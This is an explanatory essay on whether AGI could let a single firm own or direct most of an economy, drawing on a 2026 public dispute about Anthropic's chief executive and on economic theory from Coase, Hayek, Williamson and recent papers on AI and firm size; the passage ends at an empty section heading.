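# Could one firm come to own and run the economy under advanced AI, and what place would people have in it?

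## Why economies have many firms, and what one dominant firm would mean

A firm is an organisation that brings together people, equipment and money and decides what they will produce. Market economies contain millions of firms, from one-person shops to companies with more than a million employees. Managers coordinate work inside a firm by giving instructions, while prices coordinate activity between firms, as when a bakery buys flour from whichever miller offers a good deal. Economists have asked for most of a century what determines which activities a firm manages itself and which it buys from others, and their answers depend heavily on the limits of human managers and workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about all the cognitive work people do, might not share those limits, which raises the question of whether one firm could come to own or run most of an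 economy.

### The dispute of August 2026

The question surfaced in a public quarrel in August 2026. Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, spoke on the podcast *All-In* about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Baker said that several people he trusted had told him of Amodei's view that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). "Private" here means non-governmental, and Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* describes governments as the only other actors left in the scenario. A company with publicly traded shares still counts as private in this sense, including Anthropic, which listed in November (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

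Anthropic denied the story at once. Its communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called it "complete and utter nonsense", and Sholto Douglas, a technical lead at the company, pointed to a January 2026 essay in which Amodei had warned about concentrated economic power. Baker then partly backed down. In a message that Amodei later quoted and answered, Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some variation of the story and believed it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, pointed out that Amodei's answer never addressed the alleged remark. Amodei "could easily deny" it "if it were inaccurate", Sacks said, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Still, a second-hand report that the company denies and Baker has backed away from is very weak evidence of what Amodei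 said.

In his post of 15 August, Amodei described AI as "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power". He attributed this to scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve as developers train them with more computing capacity and data. He thinks open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, help somewhat but shift power towards whoever has the most chips. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, presents these remarks as a concession, but Amodei had made a similar one in February. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, quotes him then as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident". According to Kahn, Amodei also wrote that a tendency to concentrate economic power is very different from a future in which only one or a few companies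 exist.

### Leading, owning and directing

Amodei's distinction is real, and it helps to divide it further, because people who argue about "one company" may mean any of three things. One firm could lead the AI industry, with the best models and the largest share of sales. It could own most of the economy's productive assets, such as land, factories, data centres and patents. Or it could direct most production, deciding what gets made, where, and by whom. Amodei's remark about scaling laws concerns leadership of the AI industry, and extending it to the rest of the economy requires further premises. A country's only electricity supplier, for example, may own none of the bakeries that use its power. Baker's version, in which no other private company is left, implies both ownership and direction. A dominant firm, in the sense that matters for the wider economy, owns most productive assets, directs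 most production, or both.

In today's economy, a company's owners often don't run it. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, so a large fund manager like Vanguard or BlackRock holds stakes in thousands of businesses. The fund manager's staff vote at shareholder meetings and may press a board about executive pay, but they don't decide how many tyres a tyre company will make next month. If one such fund held all the shares of every listed company, ownership would be about as concentrated as it could get, but thousands of separate management teams would still set their own prices and plans.

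A marketplace platform is nearly the reverse. The independent merchants on Amazon's marketplace own their stock, take out their own loans and bear their own losses. But Amazon decides which products shoppers see first, what fee merchants pay on each sale and how late a parcel may be, and it can close their accounts. A platform with that position in every industry would direct much of production while owning little of it.

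Ownership means legal title to assets and to the income from them, with the right to decide whatever contracts leave open. Different people can hold these parts even within a single company. Anthropic's seven founders hold a special class of stock that gives them 50.1% of the votes, according to an NDTV opinion column, *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*. The column puts their combined wealth at about $140 billion, while investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. The founders therefore hold the deciding vote even though most of the income belongs to other people.

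So predicting that one firm will own most things requires an argument about finance and law, while predicting that one will direct most things requires an argument about the cost of directing them. Economists have written far more about the cost of directing.

### Coase's question

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices steer every resource to its best use, as economists of his day described. He pointed out that prices don't do this inside a firm, where a worker moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to.

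Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find out who sells what and at which price, bargain, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Economists now call these transaction costs. An employment contract avoids many of them, because the worker agrees once to follow instructions within certain limits and the employer need not bargain over every task. Coase then asked why, if firms save on these costs, one big firm does not carry out all production. He answered that organising work inside a firm is also costly, and that the cost of organising one more task tends to rise as the firm takes on more. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it from outside.

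Suppose a courier delivery costs a bakery £10, counting the time the owner spends finding the courier and chasing late parcels. An in-house delivery costs £8 with one driver, whom the owner can watch, and £11 with ten drivers, who need a rota and a dispatcher. The bakery should hire drivers until the next in-house delivery would cost £10, and use the courier for the rest.

Under this rule, if the inside cost stayed below the outside cost at every size, the economy would end up as a single firm. Coase also saw that technology changes both costs. The telephone favours larger firms by letting managers supervise distant branches, but it also favours smaller ones by letting buyers ring round for quotes. The net effect depends on which cost falls further. AI that makes managing cheaper would therefore not necessarily remove the limit on firm size, since it might also make bargaining cheaper.

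The weakness of Coase's account is that both costs are hard to measure. An economist who sees a firm stop growing can always say that the two costs must have become equal. The rule can't predict anything unless someone explains why the cost of organising rises as a firm grows.

### Why costs fall with size, and then rise

One advantage of size is economies of scale, where the cost of each unit falls as output grows. This often happens because a large cost is fixed. A drug company pays for its trials once however many pills it sells, and an AI developer trains a model once however many people use it. Sometimes the reason is geometry, as with a storage tank, which needs about four times the steel to be twice as long, wide and high but holds eight times the oil.

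These savings explain why particular industries have large firms, but not why one firm would run every industry, since refining oil cheaply gives a company no advantage in dentistry. One firm would have such an advantage across industries only if they shared an expensive input that it could use in all of them. General-purpose AI could be such an input, though a firm that owns it can also rent it to others.

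Growth also brings diseconomies of scale, costs that rise faster than output as an organisation grows, which work against these savings. The classic example is limited managerial attention. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, draw on Herbert Simon's point that people can process only so much information. Even if every relevant fact about a medium-sized business reached headquarters, no one there could think all of it through. A hierarchy helps in part by reducing the number of links between units. If *n* units each deal directly with all the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1) links, counting each direction separately, while a central office needs only *n*. For a hundred units, that is 9,900 links against 100. But information that the units used to exchange directly must now go through the head office, or it isn't shared.

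The usual remedy is to add layers of management, but each layer loses some information and intent. Oliver Williamson modelled this loss in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). If every manager supervises ten people and each level carries out 90% of what the level above intended, then five steps down from the top there are 100,000 workers, and their work serves 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the original intention. With a sixth step, there are a million workers at about 53%, so the firm has ten times the staff but nine times the useful output. These figures are invented to illustrate the model's general result, which is that a small loss at each step compounds and affects everyone below.

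Some of that loss comes from honest misunderstanding, but much of it comes from employees having aims of their own. A salesman may discount heavily in December to reach his bonus, and a department head may want a bigger department, or keep quiet about a failing project until after her review. Firms spend money on supervisors, audits and performance targets to limit this. An outside supplier who cheats or works slowly can lose the contract to a rival, a threat that an internal department seldom faces.

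The present economy offers mixed evidence about how strong these forces are. Walmart employs about two million people, so human organisations can grow very large before the disadvantages of size stop them. No company comes close to employing most of a large country's workforce, but competition law and the difficulty of financing the purchase of so many companies would also make that difficult.

### Dispersed knowledge and the planning debate

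Economists have come closest to fully discussing a single firm for everything in a dispute about socialism, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount. Ludwig von Mises began it in 1920. He argued that where the state owns all the factories and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices, and a planner cannot tell whether a railway or a power station is the better use of steel. Oskar Lange (1936) and Abba Lerner (1938) replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. In Lange's scheme, the board would announce a price, then raise it if there were shortages or cut it if stocks piled up.

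Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board could never have the information. The facts that matter for good decisions are scattered among millions of people. For example, a shipper knows of a vessel about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle this week. Many such facts are out of date by the time anyone could report them. Others are tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot easily write down or pass on. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, and that prices supply what that person needs to know about the rest of the world. In his example, when a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises, and users everywhere economise on it without having to know why.

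Hayek was writing about governments, but large companies also do a great deal of internal planning. Unlike a planner who controls the whole economy, they can check their costs against market prices. A retailer with its own lorries, for example, can compare their cost with a haulier's quote. Murray Rothbard argued in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) that a firm that absorbed all its suppliers and rivals would lose these outside prices and, like Mises's socialist planner, be unable to calculate costs rationally. How much this adds to Hayek's argument about knowledge is debatable. A planner who had all the scattered facts, and the capacity to compute with them, could in principle work out the missing prices, so the argument about knowledge is the more important of the two.

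### Why it matters who owns what

Coase explained why someone might direct work inside a firm instead of buying it, but he left unclear what owning an asset adds if a detailed enough contract could give the same instructions. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and then Hart and John Moore (1990), answered that no contract is detailed enough, because nobody can foresee every event. When something happens that the contract does not cover, the owner decides how the asset is used. That right improves the owner's position in any later bargain, and people who expect a strong bargaining position put in more effort beforehand.

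Brynjolfsson and Hitzig illustrate this with a model of a café chain that has two local managers and a headquarters. A manager can spend time learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. That knowledge stays in her head, and the café's ovens are no use without it. The parties divide what they earn by the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they would add over all the orders in which the group could form. The manager's reward for a little more effort is one third of what that effort adds when everyone works together, plus one sixth of what it adds when she works with headquarters alone, plus one half of what it adds when she works by herself, which she can do only if she owns the ovens.

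Suppose an extra hour of learning adds $60 of output in each of these cases. If she owns the ovens, she gets the full $60 ($20 + $10 + $30). If headquarters owns them, she loses the last $30 and gets only $30, so she stops learning much sooner. Total output falls, because owning the ovens doesn't lead headquarters to put in more effort when they earn it nothing without what she knows. Hayek's conclusion, restated as a claim about property, is that the person with knowledge that cannot be transferred should own the assets that depend on it.

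In the same model, central ownership can produce more than separate ownership when the cafés depend on each other, for example through a shared menu or supply chain, and local knowledge is no obstacle. Let *λ* be the factor by which joint direction of both cafés multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let *α* be the share of the original value that she could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to produce more if *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. If *α* is one half, this condition requires joint direction to make her extra effort more than two and a half times as valuable. If *α* is zero, any gain from coordination is enough.

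## The case that one firm could run most production

One firm could direct most of an economy's production only if the cost of organising work stopped rising faster than output as the firm grew. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI would bring this about. His short post contains much of the case.

### Costs that come from differing aims

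Dai starts from the claim that coordination costs grow faster than the number of people involved, which eventually stops companies from growing. He traces many of these costs to people in a company wanting different things. If a department head wants a bigger department, for example, her boss can't rely on her to say how many staff she needs.

If every worker were an AI that tried to do what the chief executive wants, which AI researchers call being intent-aligned to that person, most of these costs would disappear. Copies of one AI with the same aims would have no reason to mislead each other, so head office could ask a copy what it needs and believe the answer. Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), observing that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. Dai went further and said he could see no reason why, if maximum output is the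 only goal, it wouldn't be "best to have (copies of) one AGI control everything". He thought it plausible that some governments would nationalise their economies to get the advantage.

A firm staffed by identical workers might do badly in an economy that needs both surgeons and welders. Dai discussed this problem in a comment on an earlier paper by Carl Shulman about emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of particular human brains. A firm that used the best emulation for each job would still employ minds with different aims. If it used copies of one person everywhere, they would share aims but do many jobs badly. Dai thinks AGI copies could probably learn different jobs while keeping the same aims, though that depends on training methods that nobody had demonstrated when he wrote.

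Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the post for an AI safety newsletter, objected that differing aims might not be the main problem. He had not been at odds with the goals of the large companies where he had worked, but their plans were so big and complicated that he couldn't easily understand them. Workers who fully shared a company's aims would still need someone to explain its plan.

Dai answered with an arrangement he took from the economist Robin Hanson. Each division runs like a separate company, with its own profit-and-loss account, and the chief executive steps in only where coordinating two divisions would add value, so nobody has to understand the whole plan. In principle, such a firm does at least as well as the separate companies it replaced, and better wherever the executive finds something to coordinate. In a human firm, the executive may meddle to gain power and the divisions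 may lobby for favours, but AI workers with shared aims would have less reason to do either.

Shah saw one remaining drawback. If each division became a monopoly in its own field, the firm would have no alternative supplier when a division performed badly. He guessed that losing this kind of competition would matter little, and by the end of the exchange he was more convinced that differing aims cost companies more than other frictions do. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had also written that people with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly. The argument depends heavily on how much of a large company's costs come from differing aims, and neither man had a measurement of it.

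### Prices inside a merged firm

Dai also expects savings when monopolies in different industries merge, because they can then supply each other at marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

Suppose one company makes the only chip that works in a headset, at a cost of £20 each, and another turns the chip into a headset at no further cost. Nobody will pay £100 for the headset, but each £1 off the price brings in one more buyer a day, so 20 people a day buy at £80 and 40 at £60. The chip maker does best by charging £60 a chip, which earns it £800 a day, compared with £750 at a price of £50 or £70. At that chip price, the headset maker does best by charging £80 a headset. It sells 20 a day and earns £400, so the two companies together earn £1,200 a day.

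If they merge, the headset division gets its chips for £20. Its most profitable retail price is now £60, at which it sells 40 headsets and earns £1,600. The merged company makes a third more profit than the two companies made in total, and customers pay £20 less per headset. When the companies were separate, each added its own markup without counting the sales the other lost as a result.

Companies could make such mergers today, but a merged company is harder to manage, and Dai claims that AI would remove most of that extra difficulty. But the merger in his example would save nothing on price if several chip makers competed and already sold at close to £20. Even two monopolies could get the same gain by contract. If the headset maker paid the chip maker a flat £1,000 a day and then bought chips at £20, both companies would earn more than before. A merger is better only if that contract is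 harder to agree and enforce than the merged company is to run.

### Copying a company's best people

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) supplements Dai's argument about what AI workers want with one about what they know. Patel developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He was 25% confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

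Companies today struggle to hire and train skilled people. An automated company could spend heavily on training one excellent AI engineer and then run thousands of copies, each with the same judgement and tacit knowledge. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and put the copies on a thousand projects at once. Patel thinks management would change even more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers and write the strategy for every product.

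Patel imagines a central AI, "mega-Sundar", above these copies. A human chief executive learns about the company from filtered reports and dashboards, but mega-Sundar would absorb what all the copies had learned. It could do this by reading written summaries, exchanging internal representations directly with the copies, or updating its own parameters. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for this one role, since a single strategic decision can be worth billions.

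If this worked, it would remove most of the loss between layers of management in Williamson's model. If each level carried out 99% of what the level above intended, instead of the 90% in the earlier illustration, the level six steps down would carry out 94% of the original intention instead of 53%. Adding the sixth layer would multiply useful output by 9.9 instead of 9.

Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", but he is extrapolating from techniques that existing models use for much narrower purposes. In a footnote he considers whether firms would want their AIs to keep communicating in short messages, because having to compress a thought can improve it. If they did, some detail would still be lost as information passed up the firm.

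Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that good companies don't take over every market because corporations consist of people and so cannot replicate themselves. A company run by people can't put copies of a gifted founder in charge of a hundred industries, but an automated company could do something close to that. Patel asks why such a company would ever pay another firm's markup when it could create the necessary skills internally, and why other firms would exist at all.

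Patel suspects that better AI would allow much larger firms than today's, but he doesn't predict a single "gigafirm". He argues that a company's internal plans need an outside measure of success, which profits and losses in a market supply. A company that grew too large could keep hitting internal targets that no longer had much to do with what customers wanted. His 25% probability applies to the essay's general picture, and he gives no probability that one firm takes everything.

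Rivals that obtained a similar model could also copy their best workers. Patel expects data and intellectual property to become the main advantage in that case. General Motors could run AI engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data used to train it. Copying workers therefore makes very large firms easier to run, but it gives a firm an advantage over rivals only if it has something they can't copy.

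### When local knowledge can move

Patel assumes that the centre can obtain the scattered knowledge that Hayek thought it never could. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig examine this assumption with their formal model of a café chain. In the model, a manager should own the ovens as long as her knowledge of the neighbourhood stays in her head, however large the gains from coordination.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways in which AI makes such knowledge transferable. It turns paper archives and operating records into data that a distant manager can search. It learns tacit skills from transcripts and eye-tracking records of experts at work, or from the driving records of fleets of cars. It also finds previously unknown patterns, as in fraud detection. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer always buys peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig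 think that Walmart's head office can now know more than the shopkeeper, using machine learning and detailed till data.

Hayek's argument relied on the fact that people can't write down much of what they know. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) points out that this matters less for machines. What a trained model has learned may be as hard to put into words as a cook's feel for dough, but software can deliver the model anywhere, so headquarters could acquire a skill that nobody had explained.

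Once knowledge can move, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the ovens. As in the earlier condition, central ownership is then certain to produce more if the coordination multiplier, *λ*, exceeds 1 + 3*α*, where *α* measures a manager's local autonomy.

This condition comes from comparing the manager's rewards under each owner. Suppose an extra hour of her effort adds $60 when she and headquarters run her café together, and *α* is 0.2, so the same hour adds $12 when she works alone. If she owns the café, she gets one sixth of the $60 and half of the $12, or $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets one sixth of $60 × *λ*, or $10 × *λ*. She also gets a third of what the hour adds when everyone works together, but that amount is the same under either owner. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when *λ* is above 1.6. Headquarters always has more reason to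 work hard when it owns the cafés, so above 1.6 central ownership makes everyone work harder and raises total output.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can still produce more below 1.6 if headquarters' effort matters far more than the managers'. But transferable knowledge doesn't automatically favour the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig presented a simpler version at a workshop in September 2025, with one entrepreneur and one headquarters, in which the better owner depends on how much each side's effort adds, both alone and jointly with the other's. They also accept that headquarters' know-how could move out to the branches, and Avi Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, opens with that possibility.

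### How much headquarters can take in

With only two cafés, the model assumes that headquarters can attend to both. To represent limited attention, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suppose that there are *N* similar managers and that headquarters can process the information of only *K* of them. Central ownership then brings coordination gains for those *K* cafés only. The other managers lose the incentive that came with ownership and get no coordination in return. The sufficient condition becomes:

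*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With two managers and enough capacity for both, this reduces to the earlier condition. The table shows how high *λ* must be for other combinations, with *α* still at 0.2.

| Cafés (*N*) | Cafés headquarters can process (*K*) | *λ* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.04 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.20 |

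If headquarters can handle only ten cafés, growing from 10 to 100 raises the bar for central ownership almost tenfold. This is a formal version of the old problem of limited managerial attention. But if headquarters' capacity grows as fast as the number of cafés, the bar falls slightly as the chain grows. Under these assumptions, the chain never reaches a size at which central ownership stops being worthwhile.

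Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is raising *K*. They cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. By 2025, AI models could take in hundreds of pages at once, and some could take in a couple of thousand. They could also look up more in outside databases. These figures are only an indirect guide to *K*, because headquarters must also use the information well enough to coordinate the cafés.

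### From one organisation to the whole economy

The model compares ways of dividing ownership inside one organisation with a single headquarters. All the parties choose the owner together before anyone makes an effort, and no rival headquarters bids for the same cafés. The managers can't form a partnership without headquarters, so the model leaves out independent cafés that coordinate by contract, the alternative Coase had in mind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own predictions are more modest than one firm taking over the economy. They expect larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers.

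Merging units from different industries raises a further difficulty. The model applies the same *λ* to any combination of units, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call a quite strong assumption. It is reasonable for cafés that share a menu and suppliers, but a café and a shipyard have little to coordinate, so *λ* for that pair might be barely above 1. A shipyard that already runs as an independent company would also have an *α* close to 1, since it needs no headquarters. With *α* at 1 and ten such companies, even if headquarters could process all of them, the model guarantees a gain from merging them only if *λ* exceeds 2.22, meaning that central direction more than doubles the value of extra effort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate *λ* or *α* for any real industry.

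Their historical evidence is strongest in retail, where a chain's branches resemble each other. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock and how much of it. The share of US retail sales held by the four largest firms rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. The rise fits the model, but it came mostly from ordinary computers and the spread of national chains, and it happened within one sector.

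Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, offer a reason to expect gains from combining unrelated industries. They review economists' explanations for why one big firm doesn't do everything, from slow communication to workers' dislike of work, and find that the obstacles seem "*intrinsic* to humans but not to AI". AI agents trained in one industry may turn out to be good at another. Their work also produces data that can improve every copy in the firm, so each further unit might be cheaper to make. One firm could then gain from owning both the café and the shipyard, even though neither buys anything from the other.

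In Koh's earlier model with Chen and Elliott (2023), firms can merge or split their capabilities. As it becomes cheaper to keep many capabilities in one organisation, and as different markets come to value similar ones, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large firms that operate across many industries. Hadfield and Koh add that these firms need not have market power. That model still leaves several firms, but in the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), better coordination keeps raising the best size for a firm until, once coordination passes a certain threshold, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one.

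## The case that many firms would remain

The case for one firm depends largely on AI making big organisations cheaper to run. But Coase's rule compares the cost of doing work in-house with the cost of using a market, and AI could lower both. In the earlier bakery example, a courier cost £10 a delivery, while an in-house delivery cost £8 with one driver and £11 with ten. If AI halves all three figures, the bakery should stop hiring at the same point as before. If it halves the in-house costs but cuts the courier's to £3, the bakery should employ no drivers at all.

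### When buying gets cheaper too

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents, software that acts on behalf of a person or company, could make markets cheaper to use. Transaction costs come from searching, bargaining and checking, which agents could do at very low marginal cost. Human negotiators want to finish because their time is scarce, while an agent is limited by computing power and can run many negotiations at once. It can also start early, for example by haggling in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027.

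Making transactions cheaper also creates new costs. If job applicants can send a tailored letter to every employer, employers have to spend more on screening. Sellers may respond to better-informed shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy. Cheaper contracting could lead firms to buy more, but head offices could also use the same agents to manage their own staff, so the direction of those shifts remains uncertain.

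*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) gives a reason why buying might get cheaper faster than organising. It starts with the cost of connecting separate suppliers. If each of 100 suppliers needs its own arrangement with every other, there are 4,950 links, half the earlier figure of 9,900, which counted each direction separately. A shared protocol, a common technical standard for requesting work and returning results, cuts this to 100 because each supplier connects once to the standard. A head office achieves the same reduction, but a protocol does it without anyone owning the suppliers.

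Someone must still check the work. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, checking a task that involves *k* suppliers costs:

*b* × *k*^*γ* + *d* × *q* × *k*²

The first term covers checking each supplier's work separately. The exponent *γ* is below 1 if buyers can reuse the same tests across many suppliers. The second term covers checking that the suppliers' work fits together, and *q* is the share of suppliers for whom this matters. The constants *b* and *d* set how expensive each kind of check is.

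Suppose *b* and *d* are both 1 and *γ* is 0.5. Going from 4 suppliers to 16 then raises the cost of checking from 2 to 4 if nothing has to fit together, and from 10 to 132 if half the suppliers' work does. The model therefore supports using separate firms for research or marketing copy, where a buyer can judge each piece on its own, but not for core bank ledgers or safety-critical control systems.

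A cheaper market doesn't by itself mean smaller firms. Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI could also reduce the loss between layers of management in Williamson's model, and they expect this to produce larger firms where know-how is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing. But in law, medicine and software, know-how goes out of date quickly, and there they expect buying to win for four reasons:

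- General AI models improve faster than any one firm can adapt its own versions of them.
- A specialist can spread the cost of keeping up with its field over many clients.
- A specialist can update its system without testing the change against everything else that a large company runs.
- Clients can drop a poor specialist at once, while office politics may protect a poor internal team.

Suppose keeping a legal-research system current costs £1 million a year. A specialist with 200 clients can spread that cost by charging each one £5,000 a year. A company that needs 50 such systems would then pay specialists £250,000 a year, rather than the £50 million it would cost to maintain them itself.

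But a firm that ran 200 businesses that needed legal research could maintain one system for all of them, at the same £5,000 per business. Office politics would matter less in a firm staffed by AI, and the firm could make updates easier by letting its divisions run separate systems. Klein and Wieczorek's mechanism would therefore do more to stop a medium-sized firm from growing than to break up a firm that already ran most of the economy.

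They also expect a few massive firms to run the protocols while many tiny specialists do the work. A protocol company that controlled suppliers' identities, reputations or prices could become a gatekeeper. If it also took on legal liability for the results, it would resemble an integrated firm and direct its suppliers much as Amazon directs the merchants on its marketplace.

There is little evidence for all this. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds infrastructure of this kind, assume that *γ* is below 1 and have not tested their forecast against data on firm sizes. Their early evidence is anecdotal, mainly reports that developers can easily connect new tools through a shared standard.

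### Head-office skills in local hands

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument for central ownership assumes that local managers hold valuable knowledge, which AI then moves to headquarters. Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters already holds much of this knowledge, in marketing and supply chains, while a manual sets out many of the local decisions. AI could move those skills outwards, letting a restaurant owner forecast demand, plan stock and analyse customers without a head office. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, this would raise *α*, which measures how much a manager can achieve alone. In the two-café case, central ownership is certain to produce more only if coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by more than a certain threshold, and raising *α* from 0.2 to 0.8 raises that threshold from 1.6 to 3.4.

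Goldfarb also expects individuals to gain abilities that once required whole departments. He cites a 2025 field experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. However, a large company would have AI too, so the size of firms depends on whether one person with AI can match an organisation with AI.

He replies that small firms don't have to beat large ones at what large ones do best, as long as they can survive independently. Platforms can supply the coordination they lack. Millions of small sellers already get logistics, payments and data analysis from Amazon's marketplace or from Shopify, which provides tools for online shops, while still making their own business decisions. How independent they remain depends on the platform's terms.

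Goldfarb also argues that AI may spread quickly. By 2000, more than 90% of large US establishments used the internet for basic services, and by late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. He finds no specific reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper why more powerful AI would spread less widely. But these figures measure adoption, and one company could supply a technology to everyone and still control it. Goldfarb accepts that the outcome depends on competition between developers and on rules that allow open models.

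### Prices for a firm with no outside suppliers

Rothbard's objection is about ownership. He argued that a firm that owned everything would have no outside prices to calculate with. The economist Peter Klein (not the Klein who co-wrote *The Headless Firm*) developed this argument in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* (1996). In his account, a firm that absorbs one market can still check its costs against prices in the others, but each further market it absorbs leaves it with fewer real prices and more guesswork.

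This would make it harder to run the firm as separate divisions, as Dai proposed. In his 2019 exchange with Shah, Dai suggested that head office could close a division whose losses exceeded its benefits to the rest of the firm, but admitted that this might be tricky to judge. Suppose one division makes valves for £30 each and sells them to another that builds pumps. At an internal price of £35, the valve division makes £5 on each valve. At £28, it loses £2. For a given number of valves, the firm's total profit is the same either way, so head office can't use the valve division's accounts to decide whether to close it. A quote of £27 from an outside valve maker would show that the firm could save money by buying valves instead.

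The firm could try to recreate the missing prices by letting its divisions bid against each other for materials. Mises objected to similar proposals for socialist economies because he thought managers would bid carelessly if they weren't risking their own money. This objection is weaker for AI managers that share the firm's aims and so have no reason to be careless. Still, their bids can reflect only the methods the firm already knows.

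It could also calculate what each input is worth. Suppose a tonne of steel adds £300 to sales if the firm makes fridges and £250 if it makes shelving, and there is just enough steel to make all the fridges customers want. An extra tonne would go into shelving, so steel is worth £250 a tonne to the firm, which economists call its shadow price. A firm that owned every factory would still have the retail prices this calculation needs, as long as customers could choose what to buy.

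For a whole economy, this calculation would be enormous. To value a machine that lasts 30 years, the firm would also have to forecast what customers will want decades from now. In today's economy, markets for shares and used machinery combine the forecasts of many people who have money at stake. Calculation also can't reveal a method that nobody in the firm has thought of. The outside quote of £27 was useful because it showed that someone had found a cheaper way to make valves. A firm that owned everything could set up rival valve teams of its own, but it would have to pay for them and decide which of their ideas to try.

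Enough computing power would answer much of the argument as Rothbard stated it, though the firm would probably discover fewer new methods. The argument is also much weaker against a firm that owns most things than against one that owns everything, because a small independent sector or some foreign trade would still provide outside prices. Rothbard thought that Soviet planners managed as well as they did partly because they could refer to foreign prices.

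### Interfering only when it helps

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson asked why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. The large firm could buy the small ones, let them carry on as before, and step in only when that would help. He called this selective intervention. If it worked, nothing would limit a firm's size. Dai's proposal for separate divisions depends on selective intervention working.

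Williamson answered that a large firm can't credibly promise to leave its divisions alone. A woman who owns a workshop keeps its profits, so she works hard and looks after the machines. If a large company buys the workshop and offers her the same profits as a bonus, she may skip maintenance to improve this year's figures, since the machines are no longer hers. Head office controls the accounts, so it can charge more of its own costs to the workshop and shrink her bonus. Two independent companies could take a dispute like this to court, but courts rarely hear disputes between departments of one company. The company therefore pays her mostly a salary, and she has less reason to work hard. Williamson added that managers like to intervene, forgive failing projects too easily and trade favours with each other.

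Most of these problems would disappear if copies of one AI ran both head office and the workshop and shared the firm's aims. The copy in the workshop would look after the machines without a bonus, and neither copy would gain by hiding a failure or doing a favour for an ally. But loyal AI staff would not stop a human chief executive from meddling, and they might carry out bad orders more faithfully than people would.

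A large firm would also still have trouble convincing outsiders that it will keep its promises. A phone maker may hesitate to send its designs to a chip factory whose owner also sells phones, even if the factory's managers are honest, because the owner can overrule them. An independent factory doesn't raise this worry. A growing firm could lose business for this reason, but the loss would shrink as the firm took over more of its potential customers.

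Even without outsiders or a meddling executive, head office has to know when stepping in will help. Suppose it considers 100 interventions a year, of which 20 would each gain £5 million and the other 80 would each lose £4 million. If it approves all 20 good ones and 30 of the bad ones, it gains £100 million and loses £120 million. The firm would have done better to leave its divisions alone, even though everyone in it was honest and wanted the same thing. If better AI cut the number of bad approvals to 20, the interventions would bring a net gain of £20 million. With AI staff, Williamson's puzzle becomes much less about incentives and much more about the quality of head office's judgement.

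### Limits that would remain among machines

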